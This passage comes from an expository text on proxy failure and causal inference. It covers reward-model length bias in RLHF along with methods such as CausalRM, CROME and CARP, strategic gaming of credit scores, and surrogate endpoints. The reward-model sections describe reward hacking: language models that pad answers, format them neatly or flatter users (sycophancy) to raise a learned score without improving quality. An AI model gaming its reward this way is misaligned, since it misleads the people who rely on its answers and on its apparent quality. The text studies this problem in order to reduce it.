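An agent with a record of past actions can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that the opened box always contains the prize.

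Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to having picked the prize, although the true probability is still one half. Treating the choice as an intervention corrects this error. The choice then carries no information about where the prize is, and the model learns about the location only when it opens the box.

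The dog needs the same correction for readings it has forced. To apply it, an agent must know which events it caused, and Ortega and colleagues add that it must also know the causal structure. For example, if the choice of box had determined where the prize was, the model's certainty would have been justified.

### Learning from someone else's play

Researchers often use "confounded reinforcement learning" for a different problem, where the agent learns from the recorded behaviour of someone who could see more than it can. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example from the video game Pong. A skilled player hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent in the recordings will overestimate how good shots to the centre are. Here the hidden variable, the opponent's position,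 influences the recorded actions, whereas the hidden pressure affects whether the dog presses its button only through what the dog sees.

Li and colleagues modified DQN to allow for this. Their version, Causal-DQN, learns from what happened after the action the skilled player took. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. They tested it on twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the skilled player scores 1, ordinary DQN averaged 0.10 when it learned from the recordings, and Causal-DQN averaged 1.04.

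That is a large difference, but confounding may account for little of DQN's low score. A DQN that learned from its own play, where this kind of confounding cannot arise, averaged only 0.13. All the programs trained for one million steps, but a DQN that learns from its own play usually begins to improve only after about three million. The result is good evidence that Causal-DQN can learn from such recordings, but weaker evidence about why ordinary DQN can't.

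It also isn't clear that the method applies to the barometer. The method assumes that the hidden influences are drawn anew at every step, independently of what the learner currently sees. But in the dog's house, the same hidden pressure determines the reading and then the weather.

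## Answer length and learned reward models

Ashton's dog earned a reward that depended on the real goal, but developers of language models usually have no such reward, because nobody can write a formula for the quality of an answer. Instead, they collect human comparisons between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model's score for an answer is the proxy, M, and the quality of the answer is the goal, G. Length is a well-known example of a feature that can raise the score without raising quality.

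### From comparisons to a score

A labeller reads a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that produces a single number, r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice for this purpose, the probability that the labeller picks y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers either one is 50%. When one answer's score is 2 higher, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to generate answers with high scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers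 and the developers keep the one with the highest score.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the reward model as a lossy compression of what people value, which reduces truthfulness, tone and safety to one number. The compression tends to keep features that are easy to detect and often accompany good answers, such as length, neat formatting and agreement with the user (sycophancy). These features are also easier to produce than better reasoning.

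A small calculation shows why a reward model would put weight on length. Suppose that quality G and length L each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, because informative answers tend to be both better and longer. The reward model can measure length exactly, but it reads quality with an error of variance 1. If C is its reading of quality, the best linear prediction of G is

(3/7)·C + (2/7)·L

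With no reading error, the weight on length would be 0. The weight improves predictions for answers like those in the data, so it is not a training fault, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. But padding an answer by 2 units leaves its quality unchanged and raises the score by 4/7, as much as improving quality by 4/3 would.

### Gao and colleagues' example

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already used length as their example of causal Goodhart failure. Informativeness makes answers both longer and better, the proxy model picks up length as a feature, and optimization produces longer answers that are no better. Their experiments used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons, so they could measure both the proxy and a stand-in for the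 goal. They expected causal failure to look much like regressional failure in these experiments.

Whether quality rises with the score should depend on the optimizer. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the language model has already written. If informativeness causes both length and quality, the longer answers are better on average, so quality rises with the score, though by less than one would expect from the score, which is regressional failure. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes. It can teach the model to pad, and then the score rises while quality stays flat, or falls if padding annoys the reader. Gao and colleagues did not separate the two optimizers on this point.

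They also used length as an example of extremal failure, because longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not beyond a certain length. They thought extremal failure was the main cause of the eventual fall in gold scores. Their set-up could not show whether the gold model itself put too much weight on length, because they defined quality as that model's score.

### Where to draw length

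More recent papers put length in several different places in their causal diagrams. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the features of a prompt and answer into causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal factors, such as length. In an ordinary reward model, both kinds of factor have an arrow to the score. The arrow from length completes a side path through which a language model can raise the proxy score without improving quality.

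Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, calls such surface features a "spurious mediator" and draws this graph:

D → X → Ŷ ← U → Y

D is the answer, X its surface features, Ŷ the reward model's estimate, U the unobserved aspects of preference, and Y the true preference. The path through X leads to Ŷ but not to Y, so it is another side path. The graph has no directed path from D to Y, which, taken literally, would mean that no answer could satisfy anyone better than another. A complete version would need a path from D through the answer's quality to Y.

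In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) model the answer as depending on an intention W, contained in the prompt, and an artifact Z, such as verbosity or flattery. They assume that Z is independent of both the prompt and the intention. This is a strong assumption, because someone who asks for a summary usually wants fewer words than someone who asks for a story.

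In contrast, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat conciseness as a real cause of reward. The best level of conciseness depends on the task, and they expect it to be higher for summaries than for creative writing. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, take a position in between. In their graph, only causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, determine the true reward, but causal and spurious attributes can affect each other. For instance, making an answer clearer may change its length.

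| Source | Place of length | What follows for the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Shares a cause with quality | Length is useful for selection but unsafe as a training target |
| Yang and colleagues | On a side path to the score | Cut the arrow from length to the score |
| Fokoué | On a side path to the score | Estimate the effect of quality with an instrument |
| Lu and colleagues | Unrelated to the prompt | Favour answers that reflect the prompt |
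| Srivastava and colleagues | May affect quality or result from it | Vary quality directly and teach the model to ignore the rest |
| Kobalczyk and van der Schaar | Partly a real cause of preference | Learn the effect of length for each task |

Some of these positions are compatible because their arrows describe different processes. Length and quality can share a cause in existing answers, and length can also have its own arrow to the score inside the reward model. The remaining disagreement is about whether length matters to the reader. If it does, a reward model that ignores length cannot distinguish a concise summary from a rambling one that is equally accurate. Otherwise, any weight on length encourages padding.

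### Splitting the representation

The method of Yang and colleagues, CausalRM, tries to cut the arrow from length to the score during training:

1. The underlying language model turns the prompt and answer into a vector h.
2. An encoder turns h into two smaller descriptions, z_c for causal factors and z_nc for non-causal ones.
3. The reward head computes the score from z_c alone and learns from the human comparisons in the usual way. A penalty limits how much information z_c keeps from h.
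4. An adversarial head tries to predict the same comparisons from z_nc. Its training signal reaches the encoder with the sign reversed, so the encoder learns to remove whatever helps the adversary.
5. A decoder reconstructs h from z_c and z_nc together, which stops the encoder from simply throwing information away.

The mathematics experiments used comparisons built from OpenMathInstruct-1, a set of worked solutions, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model. The dialogue experiments used Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, with Qwen2.5-7B. CausalRM picked the better answer in 70.1% of mathematics pairs and 72.3% of dialogue pairs, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for a standard reward model. On benchmarks outside the training data, it scored 85.6% and 62.3%, compared with 83.0% and 59.7% for the standard model. GoalRM, the best of the other methods, came closer to CausalRM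 on most of these averages. After RLHF, the language model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the mathematics test problems, compared with 72.5% for GoalRM and 67.8% for the standard reward model.

These gains are useful, but none of the five steps identifies causes. If labellers' choices correlate with length, length helps the reward head predict them, so training favours keeping length in z_c. The adversary pushes length out of z_nc, because length would help predict the choices from there as well. z_c therefore collects whatever predicts the comparisons, whether or not it is causal. Only the penalty on information in z_c discourages keeping length there, and it is most effective when length adds little to the prediction.

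One of their tests came out better than this argument suggests. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the dialogue training data. If they made each addition independently, a model that picked the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right in 80% of pairs, which is better than any of the reward models did on the original data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. Compared with training on clean data, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy, while CausalRM lost only 1.7. InfoRM, which limits information but does not split the representation, lost 4.0 points, so the information limit may account for most of the protection.

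### Rewriting the training answers

CROME, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, leaves the reward model's architecture alone and adds new comparisons to its training data:

1. A large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer.
2. The same model rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the version with the better attribute counts as preferred.
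3. Other pairs get an unrelated question. For example, a long and a short answer about photosynthesis might appear under a question about tax law. Both are useless there, so the label is a tie.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. The final model trains on the original and new pairs. Ties add a loss that is smallest when both answers have the same score.

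The original comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The main test was RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers on chat, safety and reasoning. CROME was compared with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. Using Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base for a model that compares two answers directly, CROME scored 87.8%, RRM 82.5% and ordinary training 81.2%. Safety improved most, from 77.5% with ordinary training to 87.1% with CROME. The Bradley–Terry version of CROME had a smaller lead over RRM, 85.5% to 83.5%, and did worse than RRM on the hard chat questions.

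On reWordBench, which rewords answers while keeping their meaning, CROME also beat the baselines on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% from its level on the original answers in RewardBench, and RRM's fell by 21.5%, so CROME already had much of its lead before the rewording. When each model picked the best of 32 sampled answers, GPT-4 as judge preferred CROME's pick in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with ties in the rest.

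The unrelated questions are a clever way to neutralize length without naming it as a spurious attribute. But they teach the model to ignore length when both answers are irrelevant, and a flexible model could learn to ignore it only then. The paper's theorem shows that, under ideal conditions, the number of spurious attributes only weakly affects the error in the learned reward. But the theorem requires that no spurious attribute be an effect of a causal one, and length violates this condition whenever a more complete answer has to be longer.

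### Recovering the prompt from the answer

Lu and colleagues use a different signal. If an answer addresses its prompt, it should be possible to work out from the answer roughly what the prompt was. Their method, CARP, has four steps:

1. They collect 20,000 prompts with four answers each, one from an existing dataset and three from different language models.
2. A sparse autoencoder, which describes a text by a small number of active features, encodes each answer.
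3. A linear decoder learns to predict the prompt's representation from these features. Four answers to one prompt share its intention but differ in style, so the differences in style should tend to average out.
4. The decoder's squared error, s, enters the reward model's training. The model learns approximately r − k·s, where r is the ordinary reward and k sets the strength of the penalty.

They trained on 70,000 comparisons. With Gemma-2-9B-it, CARP raised weighted accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% with ordinary training to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for their version of RRM. With the 2-billion-parameter model, RRM scored 75.5% and CARP 74.5%. In best-of-8 sampling, the answers CARP chose were slightly shorter than those the ordinary model chose, and their length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 was 49.9%, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary model.

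The decoder ranked an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. But it ranked the answer people had preferred above the one they had rejected only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the signal complements human preferences. The result also fits poorly with their graph, because if the intention matters much to the labeller, a good measure of how well an answer fits that intention should predict the labeller's choice at least a little.

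The approach can make reward models less accurate on safety, because the best answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, and the request may be hard to reconstruct from a refusal. CARP therefore switches the penalty off when the preferred answer has a much larger error than the rejected one. Even so, accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2% in the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% in the smaller one.

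### Changing one attribute at a time

One way to check for length bias is to compare the average scores of long and short answers. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on their mathematics tests and found that CausalRM's average score hardly varied with length, while the other reward models gave longer solutions lower scores. That could be a bias against length, but the comparison doesn't hold quality constant. If the longer solutions contained more mistakes, a perfect reward model would score them lower too.

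*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how an attribute affects the score by asking a language model to rewrite an answer with only that attribute changed. The rewriter also makes other changes, such as correcting typos, so the method uses a second rewrite to change the attribute back and compares the two rewrites. Suppose a long answer with typos scores 5.0, a shortened version scores 5.2, and the shortened version scores 5.8 when the rewriter lengthens it again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that length lowers the score by 0.2, whereas comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives an increase of 0.6.

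The method gives the right answer on average if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions of rewriting and if their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a language model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. Part of the measured effect of length could therefore be due to the facts.

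Lu and colleagues used similar rewrites to test CARP on helpfulness questions. They lengthened each preferred answer and then shortened the result without changing its content, so an unbiased reward model should favour each version about half the time. The ordinary reward model scored 24.6% on this test and CARP 48.0%. They also compared long versions that stayed on topic with long versions that drifted off topic. The ordinary model favoured the on-topic version only 50.0% of the time, and CARP 64.2%.

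Such tests show whether length affects the score but not whether it should, because the reward model, rather than a person, scores the answers.

### What comparisons can identify

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when data on past comparisons can predict what people would choose if someone changed the answers. They give conditions that are sufficient, though not always necessary:

- The recorded choice is the one the labeller would make for that pair of answers.
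- What labellers would choose is independent of which prompts and answers they happen to see.
- A known set of features captures everything about the text that affects the reward.
- Every combination of these features can occur.

Under these conditions, the average choice among pairs with the same features equals the average choice that would result from setting the features to those values. Even then, only differences between the scores of two answers to the same prompt are identifiable, because adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change any predicted choice.

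Length makes it hard to meet the last condition. Complete answers usually need some elaboration, so few answers are both complete and brief, and the data provide little evidence of how much labellers value each property. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed the harm such correlations can do in an experiment on UltraFeedback. They defined a reward that gives truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. They then trained reward models on data in which the two properties had different correlations, and tested each model on data with the same correlation as its training data and on data with a negative correlation.

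| Correlation in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy at a negative correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test barely reveals the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, which is also CROME's source of comparisons. Unlimited data would solve this particular problem because the properties are not perfectly correlated, but real datasets are finite.

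Labellers can also be a source of confounding. For example, medical experts may ask more specialized questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. In Anthropic's dialogue data, which CausalRM used, people judging helpfulness and people judging harmlessness wrote different kinds of prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model on a version of these data that marked each labeller's objective. All three did well on the usual combinations of objective and prompt, but their accuracy fell to just below 55% on unusual ones, such as predicting what someone judging helpfulness would prefer on a prompt written to provoke harm. Mixing the combinations in training improved all three.

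The hardest condition to meet is that the features are known, because a model that has to learn them from text may learn length instead of the real cause. Comparisons alone therefore can't be relied on to identify the causal factors. CROME and CARP both use assumptions that may be good but don't come from the comparisons. CROME gets its list of causes from another language model, and CARP assumes that artifacts are independent of the prompt.

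### Random templates as an instrument

Fokoué proposes using an instrumental variable to get around hidden confounders. Such a variable changes the quality of answers, is independent of the hidden causes of preference, and affects preference only through quality. The effect of quality on preference is then the instrument's covariance with preference divided by its covariance with quality. His example is randomly assigned response templates, which constrain an answer's format independently of its content.

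Random assignment satisfies the independence requirement, but the example fails the others. A template that changes only the format does not change quality, so the denominator of the estimate is zero. A template that also improves the content still changes the format, which labellers can see. Suppose ratings rise by 1 per unit of quality and by 0.3 per unit of formatting, and a template adds 0.1 units of quality and 1 unit of formatting. The estimated effect of quality is (0.1 + 0.3)/0.1 = 4, four times the true value. Giving a reliable source to randomly chosen writers, while holding length and format fixed, would come closer to a valid instrument. It would still require that the source did not change the tone or anything else that labellers notice.

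Random templates would work well for the simpler purpose of measuring how much format itself affects people's choices, and the effect of length could be measured in the same way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preference data through targeted interventions of this kind. Developers could vary the length of an answer, hold its content fixed as far as possible, and ask people to compare the versions. If a longer version raised the reward model's score by 0.6 but people's choices justified an increase of only 0.2, the remaining 0.4 would be bias in the reward model. The 0.2 might be a real benefit to readers, or labellers themselves might favour padding, in which case a perfect model of their preferences would still reward it.

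## Credit scores that applicants can improve or game

Unlike the text that a reward model scores, people can work out how to raise their own credit scores. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. A second player, Contestant, then spends money or effort changing the features of the cases to get them accepted. In lending, Jury is the lender and the applicants together are Contestant. The goal, G, is repayment, and the proxy, M, is the credit score.

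The original game assumes that changing an applicant's features never affects whether she would repay, so every change counts as gaming. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) argue in *Causal Strategic Classification* that this assumption rarely holds. An applicant who saves money to raise her score may also become better able to repay.

### Savings and phone top-ups

Suppose a lender looks at an applicant's savings, S, and at how regularly she tops up her prepaid phone, T. Savings help her repay because they cover a bad month. Topping up a phone does not, but organized people tend both to keep their phones in credit and to repay on time. If H is how organized someone is, the graph has these arrows:

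effort on saving → S → G
effort on top-ups → T
H → T and H → G
S → M and T → M

A credit score combines a cause of repayment with a feature that correlates with repayment because the two share a cause. The lender computes the score before anyone repays, so the score is not a descendant of repayment in the causal graph.

Let the score be M = 0.2S + 0.8T. One unit of effort raises either feature by one unit, and one unit of savings raises repayment by one unit. Effort e on either feature costs e²/2. An applicant chooses efforts a and b to maximize

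0.2a + 0.8b − a²/2 − b²/2

She adds effort to each feature until any more would not be worthwhile, which happens when the effort equals the feature's weight, so a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Her score rises by 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, but her repayment rises by only 0.2.

An ordinary regression could produce these weights, even though they look careless. Suppose repayment is S + H plus luck, where S and H are independent and each has variance 1. The lender's records of savings contain errors with variance 4, and top-ups equal H plus noise with variance 0.25. The best linear forecast puts a weight of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 on recorded savings and 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 on top-ups. This is causal Goodhart failure because the score was the best available forecast until applicants responded to it.

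If all applicants respond in the same way, every score is 0.48 too high, and the lender can subtract 0.48 without changing the ranking. Correcting the scores is harder when applicants respond differently from one another. If only half of them know the rule, their scores rise by 0.68 relative to the others', but they repay only 0.2 more, and the lender cannot tell who knows the rule.

### Gaming and improvement

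Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement counterfactually. They take the outcome a person with given initial features would have if she changed them in the way the rule encourages, average it over the population, and subtract the average outcome without any changes. If the difference is positive, the rule incentivizes improvement, and otherwise it incentivizes gaming.

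By this definition, the lender's rule incentivizes improvement, because repayment rises by 0.2. Yet 0.64 of the 0.68 increase in the score comes from top-ups. The definition compares a rule with no rule, so it does not measure how much effort the rule wastes or how misleading the score becomes.

It is tempting to assume that a rule incentivizes gaming whenever it uses features that do not cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues give a counterexample with the chain X → Y → Z, where Y is the outcome and the score is simply Z. Whether people game this score depends on their costs. For instance, let raising X by x and Z by z cost

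½(1.25x² − 1.5xz + 1.25z²)

The middle term reduces the cost of raising X and Z together. An applicant who raises only Z can gain at most 0.4 after costs, while raising X by 0.75 and Z by 1.25 gains her 0.625. She chooses the second option, which raises Y by 0.75, so the most profitable way to raise the score includes real improvement even though the score has a side path.

Their main theorem concerns a procedure that designs good incentives. The procedure receives the joint distribution of the features and the outcome, along with the cost of each change. It must return a rule that incentivizes improvement, or report that none exists. Miller and colleagues show that anyone with such a procedure could use it to discover causes. Suppose we know that savings and repayment are directly connected but not which way the arrow points:

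1. Tell the procedure that applicants can change their savings for free, and that changing anything else costs more than any score is worth.
2. If savings cause repayment, some rule will improve repayment, so the procedure must return one.
3. If repayment causes savings, changing savings cannot affect repayment, so the procedure must report that no rule works.

Either answer reveals the arrow's direction, and repeating this for every connection reveals the whole graph. But old records alone generally do not determine the arrows, as the three graphs with identical data showed. So no procedure can reliably solve the incentive problem from old records alone.

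The theorem assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This holds in a broad class of models with additive noise, but fails if, for example, a cause changes only the spread of the effect. The theorem also doesn't rule out that a lender might guess a good rule without knowing why it works. Miller and colleagues say that their results are not hardness results as such, because nothing prevents a designer from getting causal knowledge in some other way.

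### Which effort a rule can reward

A lender that knows what causes repayment may still be unable to reward the right effort, because it sees only the features that effort produces. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models this problem with a person who divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities, each of which can raise one or more features.

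In their example, a teacher grades a student on a test and on homework. In the simplest version, marks rise in proportion to effort. A unit of effort spent cheating adds 3 to the test mark, a unit spent copying answers adds 3 to the homework mark, and a unit spent studying adds 2 to both. If only the test counts, the student cheats, because 3 is more than 2. If the test and the homework each count for half, a unit of cheating or copying adds 1.5 to the overall grade and a unit of studying adds 2, so the student studies. The student also studies under any other weighting that gives the test between one third and two thirds of the grade.

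If studying added only 1 to each mark, no weights would get the student to study. The student could replace one unit of studying with a third of a unit of cheating and a third of a unit of copying, get the same marks and have effort left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such substitution is the only obstacle. They also prove that if any rule that never penalizes higher features can induce a given division of effort, some weighted sum of the features can too. So even if each of a lender's features is easy to fake on its own, the lender may still be able to reward honest effort, provided that honest effort raises several features at once.

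The evaluator must know how each activity affects each feature, and Miller and colleagues point out that this is already causal knowledge. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the problem to features that lie on a causal graph and to people who only partly know the rule or the graph. It finds that computing a suitable rule can be difficult even with complete information.

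### Accurate scores and better outcomes

Rewarding the right effort can make a score less accurate. In the savings example, the original score's errors have variance 1, ignoring luck and correcting for any average shift. Suppose the lender changes the weights to 1 on savings and 0 on top-ups. Applicants then put one unit of effort into saving, and repayment rises by 1 instead of 0.2. But the new score contains all the errors in the savings records and no information about how organized people are, so its errors have variance 5, compared with 2 if the lender gave everyone the same score.

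Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, distinguish three aims: improving outcomes, predicting them accurately and estimating causal effects. Their model is linear with quadratic effort costs, like the savings example, but one action can change several features, including features that the decision-maker cannot see. They illustrate the conflict with a car insurer that cannot observe how carefully its customers drive:

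| What the insurer rewards | What happens to safety | Which aim it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owning a car | Customers who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it, which adds 2 | Better outcomes |
| Driving a minivan | Minivan drivers are often careful parents, but buying a minivan changes nothing | Accurate prediction |
| Holding a motorcycle licence | The training adds 1, but the customer becomes more reckless, which subtracts 2 | Estimating causal effects |

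The motorcycle licence is the only visible feature that directly affects safety, yet rewarding it makes customers less safe. The health ministry's vaccination target failed in the same way.

Shavit and colleagues write that if the decision-maker sees every feature, the true causal weights serve all three aims, but their formula for improving outcomes can give different weights. They limit the overall size of the weights, so the rule that most improves outcomes gives more weight to features that people can change easily. If two features have equal effects on the outcome and one responds twice as strongly to effort, the formula gives the more responsive one four times the weight.

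Horowitz and Rosenfeld focus on accuracy and trace the problem to two shifts in the data. If a score uses only correlates such as top-ups, both the features and their relation to repayment change. People with a given top-up record are now less organized than people with that record used to be. The lender can calculate a correction from old data if it knows how people respond. If a score uses only causal features that are independent of the hidden causes, people with the same savings still repay the same amount on average, but more people have savings levels that were rare in the old data, so the lender needs new data about them.

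These statements apply to true savings. Savings records that contain errors behave partly like a correlate. In the savings example, people add 0.2 to their true savings, but the score counts only 0.04 of this, which makes repayment 0.16 higher than the score predicts. The extra top-ups make repayment 0.64 lower than predicted, so the net effect is the shortfall of 0.48 found earlier.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld designed a learning method that allows for both shifts and tested it on card fraud and spam data. The features came from real datasets, but a program simulated how people changed them and what happened as a result.

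| Method | Accuracy on card fraud | Accuracy on spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores responses | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Expects responses but treats outcomes as fixed | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Expects changes in features and outcomes | 86.6% | 92.4% |

One feature in the spam data was set up to be helpful up to a point and harmful beyond it. The method that treated outcomes as fixed pushed people past that point, and its estimated accuracy of 91.2% was well above the true figure. The full method needs labels showing which features are causal, though its accuracy fell only gradually when some were mislabelled. It also required more of people. On the card fraud data, users' average net benefit fell from 0.25 with the ordinary method to −0.48 with the full method, even though more of them ended up with good outcomes.

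*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lender can sometimes make no errors using causal features alone. Suppose people repay if S + H is at least 0, where S is their savings and H, which the lender cannot see, is either −1 or 1. Everyone with savings of at least 1 repays, and everyone below −1 defaults. In between, repayment depends on H. The lender can require savings of at least 1. If everyone in the uncertain range values a loan enough to save up to 2 more units for it, they all reach 1 and repay. Anyone still below 1 started below −1 and would have defaulted, so the lender is right to reject them.

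This result holds only if hidden causes have limited influence. If H followed a normal distribution, no amount of savings would guarantee repayment. For such cases, Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result, using a loss that grows without limit when a forecast is confidently wrong. The expected loss after people respond is bounded for a model trained on old data with only causal features, but not for one that also uses correlates.

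A strict lender also burdens applicants, some of whom would have repaid without saving more. Góis and colleagues find that under fairly general conditions, applicants are worse off in the short run when a lender starts to anticipate their responses. Applicants can be better off in the long run if defaulting would have harmed them enough. Like Horowitz and Rosenfeld, Góis and colleagues used simulated responses in their experiments.

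### Learning causes by changing the rule

Miller and colleagues' theorem applies to a lender that has only old records. A lender that publishes a new rule is intervening, and the way applicants respond is evidence about causes. Shavit and colleagues use this to find the rule that improves outcomes most:

1. Publish a rule that rewards nothing and measure the average outcome.
2. For each visible feature, publish a rule that rewards only that feature to a new group, and measure how much the average outcome changes.
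3. Give each feature a weight in proportion to that change.

In the savings example, rewarding savings raises repayment by 1 and rewarding top-ups does not change it, so all the weight goes to savings. The car insurer would give car ownership a positive weight and the motorcycle licence a negative one. With d visible features, the procedure requires d + 1 rules, which the decision-maker can try on separate groups at the same time. The decision-maker does not need to know what people did to raise their scores or which hidden features changed.

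The main drawback is that the lender makes poor decisions during the search. In the savings example, the variance of the score's errors is 1 for the original score, but 2 under the rule that rewards nothing, 5 under the rule that rewards only savings and 1.25 under the rule that rewards only top-ups. The lender also has to wait for borrowers to repay or default, and it sees repayment only for the loans it makes. Shavit and colleagues therefore recommend such methods mainly where outcomes arrive soon after decisions. They also assume that new people arrive in each round, so the lender would need other techniques if applicants remembered earlier rules.

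Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, show that smaller changes to a rule can also reveal causal effects. They treat the published rule as an instrumental variable, which Fokoué proposed for reward models. Suppose the lender raises the weight on savings from 0.2 to 0.3 for a random group of applicants. Their savings and repayment each rise by 0.1, so the estimated effect of a unit of savings is 1. Raising the weight on top-ups from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.1 to top-ups and nothing to repayment, so the estimated effect of top-ups is 0.

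With the new weight on savings, the variance of the score's errors rises only from 1 to 1.05. But measuring a change one tenth as large with the same relative precision takes about a hundred times as many applicants. Harris and colleagues tested the instrumental method on partly simulated university admissions data. They built the data so that scores on the SAT, an admissions test, had no effect on college grades. Ordinary regression still produced a positive effect, an error that the instrumental method avoided.

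A rule is a valid instrument only if it affects the outcome solely through the features it is meant to change, and the car insurance example violates this condition. Rewarding car ownership raises ownership by 1 and safety by 2, so the method would estimate the effect of ownership at 2 when the true effect is 0. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a rule is not a valid instrument in the model of Shavit and colleagues, and have in mind cases such as university admissions, where the hidden causes include family background, which applicants cannot easily change. The estimate of 2 is still useful to an insurer that only wants to know what to reward, because it measures how much safer customers become.

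### Real people and language models

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran an experiment with 1,557 participants in Kenya to test how real people respond. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones, as digital lenders' apps do, but paid cash instead of making loans. For example, some participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income.

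The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular behaviours, to measure how hard each was to change. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. The average length of calls was easier to change than how much call length varied. The researchers then built rules that took these differences into account. Telling participants how the rule worked reduced the performance of standard methods by 23% on average, but that of the new rules by only about 8%.

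The experiment is good evidence that people game a rule when they understand it, and that a designer can limit the damage by measuring which behaviors are easy to fake. But in the model, changes in phone use have no effect on the outcome, so the experiment cannot show how much a real credit score would improve repayment.

Language models can make some features much easier to change, such as the quality of a written application. In the savings example, cutting the cost of effort on top-ups to a quarter would raise that effort from 0.8 to 3.2 without changing repayment. Lenders can try to detect machine-written text, but applicants can adapt to the detector too. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) covers this problem.

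A language model can also do the scoring, and then even the organization using it may not know the weights. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, propose a way to estimate them. They made artificial profiles from those of real freelancers on a European online marketplace, varied the attributes in every combination, and had a language model judge how well each profile suited a project. Because they set the attributes themselves, the results show which ones raise the score, but not whether a freelancer who acquired one would do better work. To find that out, the marketplace would have to change what it rewards and see whether the freelancers who respond do better on their projects.

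## Heart drugs and surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers may wait years to find out whether a drug prevents deaths, so they often judge it by something they can measure sooner. Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005), in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points*, define a surrogate endpoint as a biological measure that researchers use to draw conclusions about a treatment's effect on the true health outcome, and that they can obtain sooner, more cheaply or less invasively than that outcome. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes. In the notation used so far, the treatment is the action A, the surrogate is the proxy M, and the true outcome is the goal G.

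### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

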